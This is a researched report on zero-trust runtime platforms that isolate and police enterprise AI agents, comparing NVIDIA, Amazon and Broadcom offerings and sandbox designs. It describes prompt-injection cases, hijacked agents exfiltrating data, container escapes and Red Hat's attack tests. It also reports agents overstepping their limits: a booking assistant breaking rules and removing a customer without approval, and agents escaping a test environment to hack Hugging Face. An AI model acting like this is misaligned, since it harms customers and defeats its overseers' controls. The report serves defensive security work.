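# Zero-trust runtime platforms for AI agents in enterprise production

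## AI agents in production and the idea of zero trust

A zero-trust runtime platform is an environment in which a company runs its AI agents and limits what they can do. It isolates the agents' code, holds their credentials, checks each request against a policy and records the outcome. Amazon, NVIDIA, Broadcom and others have sold or released such platforms since 2025. These companies present the platforms as the way to move agents from experiments into production, where agents handle real customers, data and money. The platforms apply zero trust, an older approach to network security, to a recent kind of program, and much of the debate over whether they prevent incidents is about how well that approach suits agents.

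### How an agent works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. On its own, the model only takes in text and puts out text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it context and executes the actions it requests. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani quotes the formula "Agent = Model + Harness".

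A run begins when the harness assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an outside action such as querying a database or sending an email. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a time or cost limit. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, separates the harness from the runtime, the layer that determines where an agent runs and how it recovers from a crash.

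The model never accesses the database directly. Its requests always go through ordinary software, which can reject them before they take effect. Runtime platforms depend on this intermediate step.

Many agents connect to tools and data sources through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, which the harness can discover and call without custom code for each one. However, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. They add that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

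### What is different for a security team

A payroll program takes the same steps every month, so before it goes live, a security team can list the databases it reads and the accounts it pays from, and block everything else. Nobody can write that list for an agent with the same confidence, because the model picks the steps while the agent runs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set minimal permissions for a program whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

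Agents also act with real credentials, which are often badly chosen. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes employees who lend agents their own logins, so the logs don't show which of them took an action. Developers in a hurry give an agent an API key, a string of characters that lets any holder call a service. The key does not prove who is calling, and it tends to give access to everything the service offers. An agent with such broad access may delete an entire dataset while pursuing its goal. Even an agent with narrow permissions may gain more access by finding a forgotten credential or exploiting a software flaw.

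Browsers have read text from strangers for decades, and scheduled jobs have long held powerful credentials. An AI agent does both, and the text it reads can change how it uses the credentials.

One response is to have a person approve each step. NIST cautions that people who face repeated requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, much as users flooded with login prompts eventually approve an attacker's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners reserve their strictest approval rule, which requires several agents and a human to agree, for high-stakes actions. Under this approach, software decides whether to allow most of an agent's calls.

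### Attack and error

Prompt injection is text that causes an agent reading it to follow someone else's instructions. An attacker can type the text straight into a chat or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a web page, file or email that the agent will read later. The agencies' example is a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attack works because the model receives the owner's instructions and the outsider's text together, and language models do not inherently tell the two apart (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Attestation is All You Need*).

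Security engineers call the resulting pattern the confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission manipulates a program that has it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

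AI agents can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. Models misread requests, make up plausible information when they lack knowledge, and find shortcuts that satisfy the wording of a goal but not its intent. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximize a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case that ABC News had reported on August 10, in which an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo the removal. The harm was small, and the account mentions no hostile text or stolen password.

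Evidence that a control stops attacks does not show that it stops mistakes, or the reverse. Attackers look for ways around a control and can try a thousand times, so a filter that stops 99% of a fixed set of injected texts may stop far fewer in use. Mistakes do not adapt to controls, so one that blocks 99% of some kind of mistake in testing should block roughly the same share in production if the work is similar. Some controls also address only one of the two problems. A filter for hostile text does nothing about an agent that misreads a date, whereas a spending limit applies to both attacks and mistakes.

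### Zero trust

Companies traditionally defended the perimeter of their network with a firewall and gave broad access to anyone who had logged in behind it. An intruder who got inside could then move from machine to machine with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the case against this design in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

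*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, gives the definition that guidance for agents now builds on. It describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as already compromised. Requests must therefore meet the same requirements wherever they come from, whether a computer inside the head office or one in a café.

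Their model places two components between whoever makes a request and the resource they want:

- The policy decision point determines whether to allow the request. Inside it, a policy engine weighs the requester's identity against the company's rules and other facts, such as the time, the state of the device and earlier behavior. A policy administrator then issues the order to open or close the connection.
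- The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and carries out that order. It can refuse a request, watch a connection and cut it off.

Rose and colleagues compare an implicit trust zone to the boarding area of an airport, where everyone is trusted because they have passed through a security checkpoint. The checkpoint is the enforcement point, and it cannot control what happens inside the zone. Zero trust aims to shrink the zone by moving the enforcement point as close as possible to the resource it protects. For an agent that issues refunds, that means a check in front of the refund system as well as one at login.

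Two further principles govern what the rules contain. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Deny by default means that nothing is permitted unless a rule allows it. Denying by default does not ensure least privilege, because a single rule could still allow the agent to call every tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and they warn that an incomplete or outdated list can leave an agent with unintended access.

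The 2020 text uses the phrase "per-request", but one of its seven tenets grants access per session, and Rose and colleagues allow that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". That may suit an employee who opens a document, but an agent can make dozens of calls in a session, and hostile text may arrive partway through. The agencies give the example of an agent that sorts support tickets and relies on permissions cached at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a third-party scheduling component uses those stale permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore call for a central policy decision on each action, which is stricter than NIST's per-session standard.

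Chains of agents and tools create another implicit trust zone. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a client that authenticates to an agent platform, which authenticates separately to a tool. The client therefore trusts a tool it never checked, and the tool may accept a shared token with broad access. Red Hat proposes a new, narrowly scoped and short-lived credential for every hop. In its design, the agent platform enforces the rules, while identity and policy systems outside the platform supply them. This separation matters because the software that runs an agent is also the most exposed to text that could subvert the agent.

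### The authorized agent that does the wrong thing

Access control checks who may reach what, but an agent can pass those checks and still cause harm. Li and colleagues, who study agents on shared scientific supercomputers, describe the "hijacked authorized agent". Its login succeeds because its credentials are valid, and its file requests succeed because the user it works for may read those files. Stolen data then leaves through the encrypted connection to the model provider, which the network has to allow for the agent to work. They conclude that checking identity and context is "necessary but insufficient". An agent that has made a mistake also passes these checks, because its credentials and permissions are valid too.

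Their own proposal keeps the form of zero trust but widens what it examines. For each task, rules list the permitted files, network addresses, tools and volumes of data, and a monitor compares the agent's behavior with the list. An attacker can't get past these rules with clever wording, because they apply to the agent's actions and not to the text behind them. An attacker can still do harm through actions the list permits. In their tests of four classes of attack, the rules alone detected 75%, and the system reached 100% only after they added signatures of known attacks.

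Official guidance has not settled how to write rules of this kind. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session, that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Two weeks before the session, Booth (2026) continued NIST's series of preparatory posts with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The Australian agency and its partners gave firmer guidance in May, saying that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

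### A retailer's refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer shows where these rules would have to apply. Its agent reads support tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $100 and emails customers. In a normal case, a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The model requests the order record, then a $40 refund, then an email, and the harness executes each call.

Opinions differ on whether that job is low-risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an open specification that grants agents autonomy in four stages, places refunds "within limits" in the third. An agent reaches that stage after at least six weeks in the two more restricted ones, and it then acts first and notifies people afterwards.

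The agent also falls only partly within the scope of the original theory. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous, consumer-facing processes from their tenets because a company cannot impose its internal policies on the public. The retailer can set policy for its agent, but not for the person who writes the ticket that steers it.

| What goes wrong | Cause | What a check on each request could do |
|---|---|---|
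| A ticket contains instructions to refund a stranger's order | Prompt injection | Refuse, if a rule ties refunds to orders of the customer who opened the ticket |
| A ticket gets the agent to email another customer's address and order history to the attacker | Prompt injection | Refuse the lookup, or refuse any recipient other than the address on file |
| An attacker opens 200 tickets and obtains $95 on each, $19,000 in all | Prompt injection or ordinary fraud | Nothing, if the only rule is the $100 limit; a cap on the running total would stop it |
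| A payment call times out, and the agent refunds the same order twice | Error | Refuse the second refund, if the check can consult past refunds |
| The agent misreads the returns policy and pays for an item bought a year ago | Error | Refuse, if someone has written the deadline as a rule |
| The email promises a replacement that the retailer does not offer | Error | Little; the recipient is correct, and the fault lies in free text |
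| The customer lies about the lamp | Ordinary fraud | Nothing; every fact in the retailer's systems fits the request |
| An attacker steals the agent's payment key | Stolen credential | Nothing, if the key works outside the platform |

The retailer can state the $100 limit in the prompt or set it as a rule at the enforcement point. If the limit is only in the prompt, the model may follow injected instructions instead. A rule at the enforcement point holds whatever the model produces, as long as every refund passes through that point. But if the payment key permits refunds of any size and the agent's own code can read it, the agent can call the payment service directly and bypass the rule. The retailer therefore also has to keep the key away from the agent and confine the agent's code, for instance in a container or a microVM, so that refunds can only go through the enforcement point.

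## What vendors promise enterprises

The retailer could build these protections itself, but Broadcom, Amazon and NVIDIA offer them ready-made. They also sell the cloud capacity, data center software and chips that agents run on, so they gain when customers run more agents.

### Broadcom's Tanzu Platform

Broadcom owns VMware, whose software runs many companies' private data centers. In April 2026 it launched agent foundations, an addition to VMware's Tanzu Platform. Tanzu lets developers deploy applications without managing the underlying machines. According to Help Net Security's *Broadcom introduces zero-trust runtime for scalable AI agents*, the company presented the addition as a "secure-by-default agentic runtime" that takes developers "beyond siloed AI experiments and into scalable, governed production". Broadcom argued that companies too often build AI projects in environments cut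 off from their core data, and that its platform would let engineers run agents with the tools they already use for other critical applications.

The security promise is based on deny by default, meaning that an agent has no access to internal systems or models until engineers open each connection through a "service binding", a configured link between the agent and one service. Preset resource limits cap runaway loops, in which an agent keeps calling the model or its tools without finishing. Agents can't read each other's credentials. Broadcom also replaces Dockerfiles, developers' container build instructions, with its own verified build process, which it claimed eliminates the risk of embedded malware. Techzine's *Broadcom brings secure AI agent environment to VMware Tanzu* mentions only a reduced risk, as does VMware's launch post for Tanzu Platform 10.4, the version that introduced agent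 foundations. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because checks on a software component can miss malicious code that nobody has identified yet.

Broadcom also advertises features that were not in that release, including those VMware announced at its Explore 2026 conference. VMware's *Scaling the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) presents some of the features announced there as new and others as things the platform "will" do, without release dates.

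| Feature | In version 10.4 | Announced at Explore 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-by-default sandbox and network | Shipped | No change of status |
| Gateway for MCP tools | Shipped | Rules that hide chosen tools from agents |
| Agent Buildpack, a ready-made harness | Technical preview, an early version to try out | Can run scripts and work with files; settings for human approval to follow |
| Credential storage | Platform places credentials in the agent's own environment | "Will" move to a store outside the sandbox |
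| Agent identity | Gateway ties tool use to a verified identity | "Will" trace actions to individual employees |
| Shared catalog | MCP servers, since version 10.3 | "Will" include whole agents |

The change in credential storage matters most for the retailer. In version 10.4, a credential manager "automatically injects secrets into the agents' isolated environment". Developers no longer have to write keys into their code, and VMware says that credentials stay hidden while the agent works. But the payment key is still inside the sandbox, where the agent's code might be able to read it. VMware wrote in the Explore post that giving credentials directly to an agent "introduces significant security vulnerabilities", and it offered the outside store as the remedy. A buyer could easily miss that the outside store is only planned, because the post's opening summary lists separate credential storage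 among the platform's means of containment.

VMware also claims that the outside store will be "effectively thwarting prompt injection attacks". The store would prevent an attacker from stealing the key this way. But the attacker can still write a ticket that gets the agent to request a refund, and the platform would then use the key on the agent's behalf.

VMware says its planned identity feature will let companies limit an agent to the permissions of the user who started it. That makes sense for an assistant that an employee asks to summarize a contract. But the retailer's agent starts work when a customer opens a ticket, and the customer has no permission to issue refunds, so the retailer would still have to write separate rules for that agent.

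### The gap between pilots and production

Broadcom's launch announcement gives no figure for how many companies are stuck at the experimental stage. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, published one in *The state of AI in 2025*. It surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025. Among respondents, 23% said their organization was scaling an AI agent system in at least one business function, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with agents. No more than 10% reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

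These figures are more than a year old, and they describe what respondents knew about their own organizations. They support the vendors' observation that more companies were trying agents than using them widely, but they don't establish that weak security was the reason. A company would need to know that before buying a secure runtime in order to use agents more widely.

The two outsiders quoted in Broadcom's announcement describe different obstacles. Joe Fitzgerald, chief executive of MomentumAI, which offers services built on Tanzu, called security "a primary obstacle" for clients in highly regulated industries. Matthew Flug, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, said that organizations outside the technology industry struggle to get started and need guidance, frameworks and development kits. If Flug is right about most companies, they may benefit more from Tanzu's pre-built agent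 than from its sandbox. An increase in the number of agents in production after companies adopt the platform would then be weak evidence about its security.

### Amazon and NVIDIA

Amazon makes a similar offer to companies that run their agents in its public cloud. It previewed Bedrock AgentCore in July 2025 and made it generally available that October, promising that customers could deploy and operate agents securely at scale with the model and framework of their choice. AgentCore isolates each user's session, manages credentials, connects agents to tools and records their activity. In December 2025, Amazon added a preview of a policy service that checks tool calls outside the agent's own code. Broadcom targets customers who prefer to keep agents off the public cloud, and VMware names financial services and the public sector in particular.

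NVIDIA's OpenShell is free, open-source software. While it was "in early preview", NVIDIA described it as a way to run long-lived agents safely and in compliance with security standards. On September 28, 2026, the company declared it broadly available and made it the core of a larger design, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, reports that the design adds an optional second part, Sentry. According to NVIDIA, Sentry watches the agent from a separate NVIDIA processor and can quarantine it "in milliseconds".

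Vendors argue that a model cannot be relied on to guard itself. *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Program to secure agents* (Takahashi, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's Justin Boitano telling reporters that "an agent cannot be expected to fully police its own behavior." NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its author. The comparison fits code that tries to break out of its sandbox. But a browser's sandbox doesn't stop people from typing their card number into a fraudulent shop, and an agent runtime may likewise let through a harmful request that its rules permit.

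According to its product page, OpenShell denies access by default, grants permissions "scoped to the declared task" and enforces policy where "enforcement cannot be influenced by model output". That last promise concerns the enforcement software, but the agent may still influence people who can relax the policy. Salesforce, for example, has connected OpenShell to Slack so that users can approve an agent's requests for more permissions. If the agent writes the justification for a request, its output can affect the user's decision.

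Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI models that NVIDIA has since bought for $13 billion. In NVIDIA's boldest claim, Boitano said that, "from what we know", the new platform could have prevented the break-in if leading AI labs had adopted it early on for testing their models. *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face* (Nellis, 2026) and *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) both quote him with these qualifications, but each also paraphrases the claim more firmly, with "would" in place of "could". The claim is hypothetical, and NVIDIA sells the hardware for part of the remedy.

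Reports also differ on which hardware the platform supports. Kobie writes that it works across other manufacturers' infrastructure. Nellis reports that OpenShell uses features of NVIDIA's own CPUs to contain agents, and that NVIDIA is still working with Arm and Intel to make the system run on theirs. A company with Intel servers may want to ask which protections it would get today.

### What NVIDIA's partners have done

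NVIDIA says that more than 100 organizations are working with the Open Agent Safety Platform. Mascellino's list includes Anthropic, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SAP. Kobie describes Anthropic, Palantir, SpaceXAI and Perplexity as supporters and notes that OpenAI is not on the list. "Working with" and "support" can mean anything from publicly endorsing the software to running every agent on it, so the total is weak evidence of use.

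A few companies have made more specific commitments:

- ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows, secured its desktop agent Project Arc with OpenShell. SAP is embedding OpenShell in the runtime of Joule Studio, its tool for building business agents. GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit* describes both.
- Red Hat and Canonical, which distribute versions of the Linux operating system, were integrating OpenShell as of June 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) also announced a collaboration with Microsoft on agents for Windows.
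- CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Palantir, Perplexity and several others have "adopted" OpenShell, according to a December 1 press release from NVIDIA.

These commitments show that established software companies consider OpenShell good enough to build on. Their judgment carries some weight because a failure would damage their products too. Evidence about incidents would have to come from later results, such as how often OpenShell blocked or failed to block a harmful action by Project Arc.

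### Six claims that buyers could test

Much of the sales language is too vague to test. VMware promises "complete agent containment" and, a few lines later, a reduced risk of breakouts. A single escape would disprove the first promise, but the second could still be true after dozens. The table restates the vendors' main promises as claims that a test could disprove.

| Claim | What vendors have promised | A test that could contradict it |
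|---|---|---|
| Code cannot leave its sandbox | Broadcom promises complete containment; NVIDIA says Sentry cuts off an agent that tries to escape | Skilled testers and capable models try to break out for a fixed time, and the vendor publishes every success |
| Credentials cannot leak | Broadcom says its planned store will keep agents from seeing or leaking them | Plant a marked key, attack the agent, and search its messages, files and network traffic for the key |
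| Unapproved destinations are unreachable | Broadcom and NVIDIA deny access by default | Try blocked addresses, then try to pass data to a blocked address through an approved service |
| Runaway loops are stopped | Broadcom offers resource limits and quotas on model use; NVIDIA says it detects agents that start "sub-agents" to get around a block | Start several kinds of loop and record the cost and the number of actions before each one ends |
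| Every action can be attributed | Broadcom plans to trace actions to employees; NVIDIA says OpenShell records what agents do | Stage a set of actions and have investigators identify who started each one from the logs alone |
| Incidents fall | Broadcom promises less risk; NVIDIA says its platform could have stopped a known breach | Compare harmful incidents per 1,000 tasks in similar agents with and without the platform |

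A platform that passes the first five tests may still fail the sixth. The refund agent can pay the wrong customer without leaving its sandbox, leaking a key or contacting a forbidden address, and accurate logs would record the mistake but not prevent it. Better logs also make the comparison harder, because a company that starts recording every action will notice incidents it used to miss. Its incident count could rise in the first months even if the platform is preventing harm.

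Broadcom's launch announcement and VMware's two posts contain no test results for any of the six claims. VMware says that tracing agents' actions will shorten the time it takes to repair faults, but it doesn't give a baseline or say by how much. The endorsements come from a partner and an analyst, and neither describes a customer that had fewer incidents.

NVIDIA says Sentry responds within milliseconds, but that figure only measures how quickly it acts after recognizing a problem. A buyer would also need to know what share of escape attempts it recognizes and how often it stops an agent that is doing nothing wrong.

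The headline numbers in NVIDIA's December release measure task accuracy and speed rather than security. Agents performed tasks 60% more accurately when they had instructions for NVIDIA's specialized software tools, and a new server ran those tools up to 200 times as fast as servers with only conventional processors. The figure closest to security is for the models that CrowdStrike, Cisco and others use to classify and govern agents' behavior, which ran up to 20 times as fast. Faster classifiers make it more practical to check every action, but they can still make the same mistakes.

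Kerravala (2026) recalls in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in 2025. The flaw let code escape from its container. The toolkit is a different product from OpenShell, so the flaw isn't direct evidence of defects in OpenShell. It does show why a buyer weighing NVIDIA's sandbox claim should ask for the results of escape attempts as well as a description of the sandbox.

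## How the platforms isolate an agent's code

Descriptions of sandboxes are hard to compare because people use the word "isolated" loosely. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) gives the example of containers, microVMs and WebAssembly modules (WebAssembly is a format for running code inside another program). All three are called isolated, although they fail in different ways. A buyer needs to know how much of the machine the agent's code shares with everything else running on it, and most importantly whether it shares the kernel.

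### Why a shared kernel matters

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the processor, memory, disk and network, and other programs use these by sending it requests, known as system calls. When a program makes a system call to open a file, the kernel checks whether the program has permission, then opens the file or returns an error.

Suppose the retailer's agent writes a script to add up a week's refunds. The kernel lets the script open the refund records but not the payroll. If a flaw in the kernel lets the script get around this check, the script might then take control of every other program on the same kernel, including the software that is supposed to restrain the agent.

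In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Red Hat (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, catalogued as CVE-2026-31431. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache. Containers that start from the same image, or package of files, can share those copies. The flaw let a program with no special privileges alter the copies without passing the usual file permission checks, so a program in one container could change a file that other containers read. The exploit was a 732-byte Python script that worked every time, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists the flaw among those that attackers have used.

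Agents run more code of unknown origin than most business software does. Red Hat notes that coding agents routinely install packages and run build scripts, any of which could trigger a kernel flaw. The retailer can avoid much of this risk by not giving its refund agent a tool for running scripts, since the agent hardly needs one to do its job.

### Four boundaries, from weakest to strongest

**Restricted processes.** A restricted process is an ordinary program whose permissions the kernel has reduced. It may be unable to open most files or make certain system calls. It still uses the host's kernel, and it can see the host's network and other running programs unless further rules hide them. It starts about as fast as any other program because the only extra step is loading the rules. While it runs, the kernel spends a little time checking each call.

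**Containers.** A container gives a group of processes their own view of the machine, with separate files, network connections and lists of running programs. The kernel can also cap the group's memory and processor time. Containers start quickly because they have no operating system to boot, but they all send their system calls to the same kernel. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* warns that a "kernel bug in any allowed syscall path is a host bug." A company can reduce the number of allowed calls, but it can't block the ones its software needs.

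gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host and runs it as an ordinary user-space program. When the agent's script tries to open a file, gVisor handles the call itself and makes only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. Containers still share that kernel, but an attacker usually has to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that those few calls can reach. Each system call takes longer under gVisor, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down more than one that mostly does arithmetic. Some software also fails because gVisor does not reproduce every feature of Linux.

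**MicroVMs.** A microVM runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualization features keep its memory separate from the host's. The script's system calls go to this guest kernel, so the host mostly receives requests to its virtualization software and to simulated disks and network cards. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls one microVM and must still break out through those channels to reach the host. MicroVMs on the same host share its physical processor and memory chips, and the software that runs the virtual machines.

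Virtual machines used to be impractical for short jobs because they took minutes to start. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* explains how Amazon avoids that delay. Amazon runs the microVMs with Firecracker, the same software it uses for Lambda, which executes short programs more than 15 trillion times a month. For the new service, Amazon starts the customer's application once and saves its memory and disk as a snapshot. Each new microVM resumes from the snapshot with the application already running. The customer should load secrets after Amazon takes the snapshot, since anything in memory at that moment will appear in every copy.

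The same method lets Amazon suspend an idle microVM and restore it later. DevelopersIO, a technical blog that InfoQ cites, tried this with a small web application and found that the application kept its state.

According to the newsletter The Code, sandbox vendors advertise start-up times of 100 or 150 milliseconds, but an agent's first response may take three seconds. The three-second figure is an illustration, not a benchmark. The advertised time often covers only a stripped-down kernel reaching an idle prompt. A working sandbox must also attach its files, set up a network connection, start Python and load large libraries, and much of that work would take time in a container too. A retailer whose customers wait hours for a reply to a ticket would hardly notice the delay.

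One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ calculated that the smallest Lambda microVM, with one virtual processor and 2 GB of memory, costs $3.03 a day, more than nine times the spot price of Fargate, Amazon's container service. Running the microVM continuously would cost about $1,100 a year, and suspending it between tickets would cost less. The comparison with Fargate favors containers because spot prices are discounts on capacity that Amazon can take back at short notice.

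### OpenShell's layers

NVIDIA's OpenShell can use more than one of these boundaries. The operator picks a "compute driver", which creates the sandbox. NVIDIA offers drivers for Docker and Podman containers, for microVMs, and for Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Two companies running OpenShell can therefore have quite different protection against a kernel flaw.

With every driver, OpenShell adds its own restrictions around the agent, on top of the internal guardrails that NVIDIA notes coding agents such as Claude Code already have. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, OpenShell's restrictions still apply when the agent runs code it has generated or launches other programs.

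Landlock, a Linux feature, protects files by letting a program give up access to parts of the disk, for itself and for every program it later starts. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent can by default read system folders and write only to its working folder and a temporary one. The kernel blocks all other file access, so if injected text leads the agent to try to replace a system program or read a login key stored elsewhere, the attempt fails.

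OpenShell has two sets of file rules, and only one is strict by default. A built-in baseline hides OpenShell's own private files, and the sandbox won't start if the kernel can't enforce it. The company's additional rules default to "best effort", so OpenShell may skip some that it can't apply, record a high-severity warning, and start the agent anyway. A retailer that wants all its file rules to hold needs to change the setting to a hard requirement or make sure somebody reads the warnings.

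OpenShell restricts the agent's processes with an unprivileged identity and a system-call filter. The agent runs as an ordinary user, and OpenShell rejects any configuration that would run it as root, the Linux administrator account. The filter uses seccomp, a Linux feature that stops selected system calls before the kernel carries them out. It blocks calls that attach new file systems, inspect the memory of other programs or load code into the kernel, and operators cannot relax this list. The filter also leaves an attacker with less kernel code to probe for flaws, although it must still allow the calls the agent needs to open files and start programs.

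User namespaces, a further protection, are off by default on Kubernetes. They map the administrator account inside a container to an unprivileged user on the host, so code that escapes the container has few privileges there. NVIDIA recommends them for clusters without GPUs, but has not verified that they work with the plug-in that gives containers access to GPUs. A company that runs its own models alongside its agents may have to test the combination itself.

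A separate program, the supervisor, controls network traffic. With Docker or Podman, the agent's container has no network connection. Its requests travel through a private channel to the supervisor, which connects to the outside only if a rule allows the destination. Software inside the container can't bypass the supervisor by ignoring its proxy settings, because there is no other route out. A microVM sandbox likewise has no network card and reaches the supervisor through a direct channel. On Kubernetes, the outer barrier depends on a network plug-in that enforces the cluster's traffic rules, and NVIDIA tells operators to check that their plug-in enforces them.

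In the design that NVIDIA documented in June 2026, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. It now runs outside the agent's workload. In the Docker and Podman versions, however, the private channel connects programs on the same kernel, so a kernel exploit could still reach the supervisor. An exploit inside a microVM would first have to break out of the virtual machine.

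OpenShell locks some of these controls when it creates the sandbox and lets operators change others while the agent works. NVIDIA divides them as follows.

| Layer | Mechanism | Changes while the sandbox runs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock | None; the operator must destroy the sandbox and create a new one |
| Processes | Unprivileged identity and seccomp | None; the operator must create a new sandbox |
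| Network | Supervisor | Operators can edit the rules or approve a blocked address |
| Credentials for outside services | Supervisor, which keeps the real keys | Operators can attach, replace or revoke them |

The division partly follows from how Linux works. A process that has restricted itself with Landlock or seccomp can add restrictions but can't remove them, so a hijacked agent can't recover the access it gave up. But operators also have to rebuild the sandbox to correct a file rule.

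Network rules are easier to loosen, and an approved address stays open, even after a restart, until an operator removes it from the policy or destroys the sandbox. If an employee of the retailer approves a courier's website so that the agent can trace one parcel, the agent can also send data there while handling later tickets. Using short-lived sandboxes limits how many of these exceptions build up.

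### Red Hat's test of two sandboxes

In July 2026, Red Hat tested whether OpenShell and a microVM protect against the same things. It ran three copies of the same coding agent on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. The first ran under OpenShell in an ordinary container. The second ran without OpenShell in a microVM created by Kata Containers, an open-source project. The third ran under OpenShell inside the same kind of microVM.

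The testers first ran a command that tried to send secrets to an outside server. They ran it without involving the model, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have refused. They then ran the page-cache exploit.

| Attack | OpenShell only | MicroVM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an outside server | Blocked | Secrets left | Blocked |
| Exploit the kernel flaw | Host compromised | Blocked | Blocked |

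The microVM let the secrets out because it does not distinguish a connection to an attacker's server from other network traffic. OpenShell's network rules stopped the theft, but they depended on a kernel that the second attack could corrupt.

Red Hat sells OpenShift and chose two attacks that matched the strengths of the two products, so the test doesn't show how either would do against a wider range of attacks. The attempted theft used an address that the rules did not allow. Sending the same data through an approved service would have been harder to stop. NVIDIA has also reworked OpenShell's isolation since July, so the exploit might have a different result against the current version. The test does show that data can easily leave a microVM without network rules, and that network rules did not protect the host from this exploit.

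### An AgentCore session from start to finish

Amazon's AgentCore gives every session its own microVM by default. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, from Amazon's cloud division, sets out the stages:

1. The retailer's software sends a first request with a session ID of its own choosing. AgentCore creates a microVM with separate processing power, memory and files.
2. Further requests with the same ID go to the same microVM, where the agent finds its earlier work.
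3. When the agent has no request or background task to handle, the session becomes idle. After 15 idle minutes, by default, AgentCore stops it.
4. AgentCore also stops the microVM after a maximum lifetime, by default eight hours, when the retailer's software asks it to, or when the machine fails a health check. It then destroys the microVM and wipes its memory.
5. If another request arrives with the old ID, AgentCore starts a new microVM, which can run for up to another eight hours.

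The eight-hour limit thus applies to each microVM, not to the session, which can resume many times. The idle limit relies on the agent's code to report whether background work is still running. A faulty or hijacked agent could keep reporting that it is busy, and AgentCore would then leave the microVM running until it reached its maximum lifetime.

Wiping the machine keeps one customer's data out of the next customer's session, as long as each customer has a separate session. AgentCore does not check this, and AWS leaves it to the retailer to track which session belongs to which customer. If a bug in the retailer's software sends two customers' tickets with the same session ID, both go to the same microVM, and the agent may answer the second customer while the first customer's address is still in its files.

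Persistent storage weakens the clean start. A company can attach a folder that survives when the microVM stops, so an agent can continue a long job, but any harmful files in the folder survive too. If an injected instruction gets the agent to save a misleading note about the refund policy, the agent may read that note after AgentCore has replaced the microVM. File permissions would not prevent this. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the system stores permissions on these folders but does not enforce them within the session, because the agent is the microVM's only user.

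The microVM offers little protection against what happens inside it. Any code there can obtain the credentials of the agent's AWS role, so AWS tells customers to give that role few permissions. Each microVM also contains a small management server that can provide a command shell, and AWS warns customers not to let an agent's web tools connect to that server. An agent that connected could disrupt its own session but could not use the server to reach other sessions.

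Amazon and the customer share responsibility for patching. Amazon always patches the kernel. If the retailer uploads only its code, Amazon also patches the programming language's runtime until support for that version ends. If the retailer supplies a container image, it has to rebuild the image with current components itself. A company can therefore be running a year-old library with a known flaw on a newly patched kernel.

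### Longer sessions on AgentCore Instances

AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* states that the newer Instances option runs agents on virtual servers in the customer's own account, with a different security model from the microVMs. Sessions can last 14 days and use graphics processors, according to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore*. Several agents can work on one server and exchange files through a shared folder.

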